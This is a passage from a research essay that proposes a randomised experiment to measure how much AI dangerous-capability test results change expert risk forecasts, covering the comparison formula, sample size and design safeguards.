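A researcher could deal with several of these problems by randomly choosing which experts see the test results. None of the studies above did this. Hong and colleagues randomised who could use AI models, but everyone in the follow-up forecasting survey learned the trial's results.

The experts would first forecast the test results themselves, along with several outcomes that will be known within a year, such as whether an outside evaluator will confirm a dangerous capability. One randomly chosen group would then read the full release. The other would read the same release without the test results, and both would forecast again:

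effect of test results = average revision with them − average revision without them

Suppose the first group raises its estimate of the chance of a major cyberattack from 30 to 42 percent, and the second raises its estimate from 30 to 37 percent because the product news alone shows that the model is more capable. The test results account for the other 5 points of the first group's increase. Comparing the groups separates the test results from the product news that arrives with them in a system card, and other news that day should affect both groups equally. The researcher would also compare the groups when measuring the news in bits, because careless or random changes in people's answers produce a positive relative entropy even without news.

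If individual revisions have a standard deviation of 15 points, the experiment would need about 140 experts in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point effect. That is about 280 people, slightly more than the 264 who answered both of the institute's panel surveys.

The second group must not learn the results elsewhere, so the developer would have to share the release with the experts in confidence before publishing it. The researcher should also tell everyone that their copy may be incomplete, because experts who notice that the test results are missing may otherwise assume the results were bad. To check for anchoring, the researcher could skip the first round of forecasts for a random part of each group and see whether their final answers differ from those of the rest of the group.

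The experiment would probably overstate how much people learn from an ordinary release, because the experts would have to read results they might otherwise miss in a long document. But it could help answer a question that the 2011 European stress test left open. A third group could see only the verdict, such as Critical. If its forecasts changed as much as those of the group that saw everything, the detailed data added little to the verdict for those experts.
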